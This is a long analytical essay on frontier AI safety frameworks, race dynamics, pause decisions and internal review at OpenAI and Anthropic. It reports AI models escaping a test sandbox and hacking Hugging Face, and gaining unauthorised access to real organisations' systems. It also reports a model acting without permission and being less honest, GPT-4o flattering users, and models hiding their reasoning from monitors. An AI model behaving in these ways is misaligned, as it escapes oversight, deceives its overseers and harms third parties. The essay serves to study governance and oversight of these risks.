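| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

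The median score was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore does not depend on unsolved technical problems. This is especially true of governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Risk analysis is harder, and even the best provisions combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a company can argue about what they mean after seeing the test results.

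The scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. xAI promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. Its draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds that the final version omitted, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The ranking also depends on what the assessor counts. AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this ranking because its framework made more explicit promises. SaferAI, where the researchers did this work, had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

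Firm promises carry some legal risk. California law allows fines of up to $1m each time a company violates its own framework. In the earlier example of a release worth $1bn, the maximum fine for one violation is a thousandth of the gain. That is too small to deter the company from breaking a clear rule, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one.

### A race between two teams

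Competition can make a company want to loosen a rule it sincerely supported when writing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

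A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk ε of disaster for nothing. Cutting safety stops paying when the two effects balance:

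s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.54. The rival then has the same reason to cut, and once both are at 0.9, their chances are equal again but each has an expected value of only 0.45. Each team can still raise its own expected value by cutting further, until both reach a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it was with full safety.

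Now let e = 0.5, so that the teams mind losing half as much. With full safety, each team's expected value is 0.75, because it also gets something from a rival's success. A cut to 0.9 would lower that to about 0.74, so neither team makes it. The formula gives these results for two and for five teams:

| Teams | How much they mind losing (e) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
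| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The race is more dangerous when the teams can see one another's capabilities. If e = 1, the leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because anything higher would let a rival with no precautions overtake it. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead, and therefore the average safety level, is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

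The model leaves out a great deal. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements and face no courts, customers or regulators. Safety always slows a team down, although in practice a reliable AI system may sell better. Nothing goes wrong before the race ends, and no team is naturally more careful than another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.

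Later papers change some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds and makes careless developers bear the risk themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the shared disaster and reaches the bleaker result that players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a developer who holds back still suffers if a rival causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's own interest, because the prize may be smaller than it looks and racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, companies overestimate what they lose by coming second, and convincing them of this would make the race safer without any new rule.

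### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors went on with weaker protection, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also admitted that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, and that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic might later need safeguards that no company could provide alone. The RAND Corporation, for example, had judged that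 security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do, but stronger security against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report.

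An appendix still contains a conditional form of the pause. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The policy includes no promise to delay when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

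The model supports only part of Anthropic's reasoning. In the model, a losing team's precautions achieve nothing, as Anthropic argues, but a team that drops out makes the race safer because the remaining teams face one fewer rival. With e = 1 and μ = 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%. A pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. It may be, but it scored only one percentage point above OpenAI in the assessment of frameworks, which was made before the change.

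Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote in an online discussion of the essay that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Another participant asked where he had called it empty in advance.

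Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a halt. A company that no longer has to stop can be more honest about the danger. They still regretted the loss of the promise, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have convincingly signalled to governments that the risk was serious. They suggested unconditional promises that Anthropic could have kept, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or getting the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

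This last suggestion is the most useful because it doesn't depend on knowing whether Anthropic would really have paused. A promise that a company will probably break is worth little, but the company can replace it with smaller ones that it will keep. Anthropic's non-binding goals are a weak replacement by that standard. Williams and Freund feared that rivals would take the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks, but when they wrote, it was not yet clear whether any had.

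### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development of a Critical model, and in July 2026 its critics thought it was time to apply that rule. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a closed test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

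Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked OpenAI whether the models had met the definition. The company did not answer, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but thought this could be disputed. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough, since none was known to have given the models deep control of a computer's operating system.

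OpenAI and its critics had already argued over the framework's wording in February. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High in cybersecurity, and critics said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or working against OpenAI's staff when they used it on a large scale. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had not shown. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July attack had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could not use the same defence again.

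OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September, about seven weeks after the attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then paused some of its training and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI did slow down, but it chose when to do so, and outsiders could not tell whether the written threshold had influenced the decision.

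OpenAI had evidence from a real attack, which is stronger evidence of capability than most tests. The dispute arose because the company alone decided how to interpret that evidence and had set no deadline for doing so. It could fix this with a sentence or two promising to treat a model as Critical after any incident that plausibly meets the definition, and to publish its reasons within a fixed number of days if it concludes otherwise. A false alarm would then cause a short pause, and OpenAI would have to make its case while the incident was still fresh.

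### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September, each time after an incident with its own agents. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but it did not stop training its most capable models altogether.

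These decisions can fit the race model, even though each company slowed down without an agreement that the others would do the same. The model predicts that companies will be less cautious than would be best for everyone, but not that they will abandon all caution. It also predicts that a leader will be more cautious as its lead grows. A company that believes it is a few months ahead can lose two weeks and still expect to be ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead follows the same logic.

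The pauses also came after a kind of harm that the model leaves out. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers long before anyone had won the race. In terms of the earlier rule of thumb, the incident raised both p, the estimated chance of serious harm, and L, the loss that OpenAI itself could expect to bear. A company in that position can pause out of ordinary self-interest. It is encouraging that small accidents can make companies careful before a large one, but this doesn't help if a disaster comes without smaller ones first.

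Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had set it back against competitors, and cited this as a reason for common standards, so that a careful developer would not lose ground. OpenAI has some interest in saying this, since common standards would also slow its rivals, but its account fits the model well. A company that stopped for several months, before any incident and while its rivals were catching up, would be stronger evidence against the model. None of the 2026 pauses met those conditions, so they give little reason to expect a long unilateral halt.

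### Contracts, shares and staff

Large computing contracts make a halt more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517bn in the eleven months to August 2026. If the full amount were binding and spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $1bn a week. During a pause in training, the company could still use the computers to serve paying customers, so not all of that money would be wasted. But the company needs growing revenue to pay for the contracts, and customers who want the best model may leave if a rival releases a better one. A longer halt would make it harder to pay for capacity that the company ordered when it expected faster progress.

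Employees' shares can also affect a decision to stop, because employees often do the work it depends on. An engineer with $5m in company stock would lose $500,000 if news of a delay cut the price by 10%. That loss would be immediate and certain, whereas the accident the delay prevented might never have happened anyway, and nobody would thank the engineer for preventing it. Shares do give staff a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but they add no reason to care about the harm it would do to everyone else.

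Many employees evidently do care. In November, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people about unreleased models that were hard to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us". On the day the story appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time. The story may not have caused the fall, but Anthropic would now have to announce any pause under these market conditions. The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of the staff. Their views suggest that owning shares does not keep everyone silent, but are weaker evidence of what most employees want.

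### Proposals to slow down together

If competition keeps any one company from stopping for long alone, the obvious remedy is for several to stop together. In the two-team example with e = 1, an agreement to keep full safety would double each team's expected value from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.9 would get 0.54, so each would need a way to catch the other cheating.

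In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, then coordinate the pace of progress among themselves, and then seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman matched that commitment, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said that the details remained to be worked out. Amodei thought that democracies would feel unable to slow down much for fear of losing their lead over China, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have accepted checks before, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

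*Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that OpenAI called for ways to reduce the pressure of the race in November 2025. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected AI to speed up advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring could improve. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on the proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (People Matters) reports that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

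Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4, so a lower number means a better model. Every developer can calculate perplexity without relying on a panel's opinion of whether a model is "severe" or "acceptable".

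Perplexity is an imperfect measure of danger. It depends on the text that developers use and how they divide it into tokens, so they would have to agree on both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the training that OpenAI paused in August. Pachocki and OpenAI propose combining perplexity with other measurements, and any limit would probably have to rely heavily on those.

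OpenAI also offered to publish its own progress on perplexity, although the figure is commercially sensitive. Publishing it before companies agree on a limit could encourage risk-taking, since teams in the race model take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. Once a limit is agreed, the same figures would help each company check that the others were keeping to it. It would therefore be safer to settle the limit first, or to share the figures only with an outside body.

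Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted. Altman linked the proposal to the White House accord of September, in which six technology companies promised to develop safety standards, but that accord is not legally enforceable. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, while the Democrats' midterm victories have made new safety rules in Congress more likely. A voluntary limit would also have to cover companies that have shown little interest in one. A developer could train a more capable model in private and report the perplexity of an older one, so someone from outside would need access to the training runs.

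## Internal review before training and release

A limit on training or release works only if someone notices that a model has reached it. Inside a company, staff test the model, a team argues that it is safe enough, reviewers look for flaws in the argument, and an executive decides whether to proceed. Each sees mostly what the people before them passed on, so if the first tests miss a hazard, nobody later is likely to find it. A warning can also become weaker each time someone summarises it.

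Large firms in other industries often divide risk management into three lines. The first is the people who build and sell the product, who manage its risks from day to day. The second is reviewers who check their decisions and have no product of their own to defend. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board and test whether the other two groups do their jobs.

### How a case for release moves through OpenAI

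When OpenAI has a new model that may be good at cyberattacks, staff first run automated tests under the company's Preparedness Framework. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. The results, and anything odd the testers noticed, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from several parts of the company.

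The group can find that the model is below or above the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts. For a model above the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, show how well the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk. They might claim, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions. Past cases of the model lying to a user or trying to escape a closed environment would count against that claim.

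The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or proposes tighter conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours asking for fixes over opposing release. The chief executive then decides. Members of the group serve one-year terms and OpenAI's leaders choose whether to reappoint them, so a member who objects too often can lose the seat without being dismissed.

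In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to record why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This record could be useful to later critics because the company has to write it before knowing how the release will turn out.

The advisory group's role in earlier decisions is less certain. In November 2026, OpenAI said only that the group "may" examine the conclusions of the safety reviews done before internal use and release.

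In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework's wording requires and which it only permits. The conclusion in their title is a fair reading of the text, since the chief executive may overrule any recommendation. In practice, the procedure still constrains him somewhat, because OpenAI has to record the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary. If he ignores a warning, he leaves evidence that directors or prosecutors might later find.

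### Anthropic's single approver

Anthropic gives more power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who can block training or a release by withholding approval. Under the policy in force in 2025, the riskiest cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

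In October 2024, Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can. But a chief science officer has a personal stake in the research he is asked to approve, so he is not a second-line reviewer in the usual sense. OpenAI's advisory group has more people who can disagree with one another, but it has no power to stop anything.

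| Decision | Person or body | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Release at OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises only |
| Release at OpenAI | Chief executive or his delegate | Decides |
| Release at OpenAI | Board, through its safety committee | Can reverse the decision |
| Large RL run at OpenAI, under guidelines of September 2026 | Research lead or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist | Each can veto |
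| Training or release at Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve |

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Companies often add reviewers to make a decision safer. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model has a serious hazard and each of three reviewers would miss it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in

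0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases nobody can see the hazard, perhaps because all three rely on a test that does not measure it. In the other 80%, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. Each still misses it 30% of the time overall, so

0.2 + 0.8 × q = 0.3, which gives q = 0.125.

The chance that all three miss it is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%.

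That is more than seven times the earlier figure, even though each reviewer still catches 70% of hazards. A board that checked the reviewers one at a time would therefore see no reason to worry.

Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would barely change the share of hazards that every reviewer misses. Replacing one of the three with someone who also misses 30% of hazards, but for unrelated reasons, would cut that share to about 6%. Even an outsider who missed half of all hazards would cut it to about 11%.

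| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 2.7% |
| Three, shared blind spot | 20% |
| Four, shared blind spot | 20% |
| Two with the blind spot, one without | 6% |

The 20% figure is an assumption, and a real company would struggle to measure its own. Reviewers who read the same reports or answer to the same manager are likely to share a blind spot. A reviewer who gathers new evidence is therefore more useful than one who carefully rereads the existing evidence.

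Vetoes can also block safe models. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and any of them can stop a release, the company will hold back about 14% of its safe models. After a few such delays, executives may start to look for reviewers who agree with one another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised bad ideas and reinforced people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

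OpenAI had added a training reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People often like to hear that they are right, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

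The training reward and the user trial both measured whether people liked the answers, so they would miss the same problems. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in the trial, so the result added little evidence. The expert testers' judgments were the only evidence likely to have different flaws, and the decision-makers gave them too little weight.

OpenAI's formal review process would probably not have caught the problem. Its Preparedness Framework, revised ten days before the release, covers small updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Flattery is not one of the dangers the framework tracks, and the revision had removed persuasion from the list. The people running the process were also changing. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that month that most of OpenAI's safety-focused leaders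 had left or moved to other work, though nothing suggests that this affected the update.

OpenAI had some reason to release the model at the time, because the testers had only an impression that something was wrong, and OpenAI could reverse the release within about a day, which limited the damage. But waiting would have done little harm, since the previous version still worked, and a few days of investigation might have found what had bothered the testers. OpenAI mistakenly treated the lack of a test for flattery as a good result. Afterwards it promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release even when other test results looked good.

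### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for problems of this kind. Since August, the company had required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest, acted without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

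The model had also improved in a way customers would like. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less "lazy" than earlier models when a task became difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the limits the user had set. An agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also try to get past restrictions. OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2025, when a quality that users enjoyed came with a harmful one, but this time it had tests for the harmful quality.

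| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Good automated tests; users liked it | More persistent on hard tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers' impressions | Worse results than its predecessor on alignment tests |
| Who explained the decision | The company, without naming a decider | The head of safety systems |
| What waiting would cost | Little, because the old version worked | Some sales, with a predecessor less than a month old |
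| Decision | Release, then withdrawal | No release |

The difference in authority is harder to judge than the table suggests. Jain explained the decision in public, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, also supported it. Mowshowitz noted that Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Since Jain and Altman agreed, the episode does not show whether Jain could have stopped a release that Altman wanted.

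Holding back the flagship model probably cost OpenAI only a modest amount, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Releasing it also carried unusual commercial risk. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. Another incident then could have cost far more than a few months' sales of a slightly better model. Commercial interest and the test results therefore both favoured holding the model back. A model that customers loved but that failed on alignment would be a harder test of OpenAI's review, and the GPT-4o update came closer to that.

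Outsiders cannot fully assess the decision. OpenAI has not published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, so "didn't quite meet the bar" could describe a narrow miss or a large one. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI fixed the bar before it saw the results, what the advisory group recommended, or whether anyone argued for release. If earlier models had passed with similar scores, the decision would mark a change in standards, but if the new model was far worse than any of them, the old standards might have stopped it too.

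### The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety staff

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company called the change streamlining, and senior staff in existing teams took over the team's responsibilities. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

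OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The newspaper and the company disagree about whether the team still exists, but they describe much the same division of work.

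There is a reasonable case for that division, since a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. But each specialist might find one part of a danger tolerable while nobody assesses the whole. For example, specialists who each look at only one ability may not worry about an agent that is fairly good at hacking, deception and improving its own code.

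An earlier change, in July, is more relevant to independence. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had merged safety into research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which had made the safety work harder to coordinate, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*.

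Glaese had experience in safety, having led OpenAI's alignment work. But a manager responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them privately, before they reach anyone above her. Under the September guidelines, Jain, who replaced Heidecke and reported to Glaese, was to have a veto over large training runs. A veto is harder to use when it stops work that one's own manager is responsible for. OpenAI did slow Astra in August and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the reorganisation evidently did not end its caution. The company did not disclose who had made the August decision.

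### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case requires a team to argue for its conclusion, where reviewers might otherwise see only a table of test scores. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits that argument to a given context. The limit matters because an argument about a model in a sealed environment is weak evidence about the same model with internet access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea to frontier RL runs.

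A case for a training run might start from the claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The team would support this with narrower claims: that the training does not reward cheating, that the model cannot leave its environment, and that monitors would catch it in time if it tried. Each claim needs evidence that a reviewer can challenge.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for gathering much of that evidence. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit. They would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block the training run if that rate exceeds a set level. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Teams would also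 use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own environment, and would store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

Besides the dissent report and the senior leaders' vetoes, the guidelines would hold the managers in charge of the run accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident, IT之家 reported. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor, so the incentive would work better if someone else classified incidents.

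The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

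Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without checking it properly. All three organisations in the process shared the assumption it was meant to test. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

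An AI company can easily make a similar assumption, even without 30 years of safe flight to point to. A team that has finished several training runs without an accident, and has booked computers for the next one, will expect to find that the next run is safe. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution because somebody has to argue that it is unsafe. The report would be stronger if the dissenter came from another part of the company and could order new tests. The team could also state in advance which results would make it abandon its case for safety.

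Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about listing known dangers and answering them one by one, because this leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and to give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the power to object would not be limited to a single level of management.

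The claims within a safety case can also fail together. Several monitors may all depend on the model writing down its real reasoning, and a model that learned to conceal that reasoning would defeat them all. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November will examine some of these claims, including whether the training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards. The September guidelines cover only RL training, so a model can have an excellent safety case for its training and none for its internal use or release.

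### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's process for reviewing each model works. Listed companies and banks have long had such auditors. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that anyone does such auditing across a whole AI company, although several developers pay outsiders to test particular models. The paper divides the work that internal auditors could do into three levels.

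| Level | Example of what an auditor would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model really does | Quickly | High |
| System | Whether monitoring and access controls work in daily use | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the people who can stop a release receive the evidence | Slowly | Low |

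Checks on systems and governance need less expertise in AI and could still find serious faults. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that, before the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. An auditor could have found this gap by comparing a list of those activities with a list of what the monitors covered. After the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, an auditor could have checked when OpenAI set the required score, without having to judge the model.

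An annual audit would be too slow for some controls. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company might release three between audits. The paper recommends different schedules for different controls. A company could check its monitoring continuously, review its committees once a year, and conduct a rapid review after an incident.

Companies choosing auditors have to balance secrecy against independence. Employees can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but they share its culture and often own stock in it. An outside firm is more independent, but hiring one creates another way for secrets to leak. The paper favours having an employee lead the function and bring in outside specialists. The company could let the specialists study the most sensitive material in a secure room where they cannot copy anything, or give them access for a limited time.

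The effect of an audit also depends on the board that receives it. At OpenAI, where the charity's board and the company's board have had nearly the same members, an auditor might deliver a damning report to people who had approved the decision it criticizes. At founder-led companies, a formally independent auditor may still hesitate to challenge the founder. Audits also usually measure a company against its own rules, so auditors may correctly report that everyone followed a capability threshold even if it is too high.

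### What stronger risk managers did for banks

AI companies have had these arrangements for too short a time to show whether they prevent harm, but banks have a longer record. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with pay closer to the chief executive's, and if the directors on its risk committee were experienced and met often.

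Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk the next. The score measured risk managers' rank and pay as well as whether a bank had them, so the study suggests that their standing within the bank matters.

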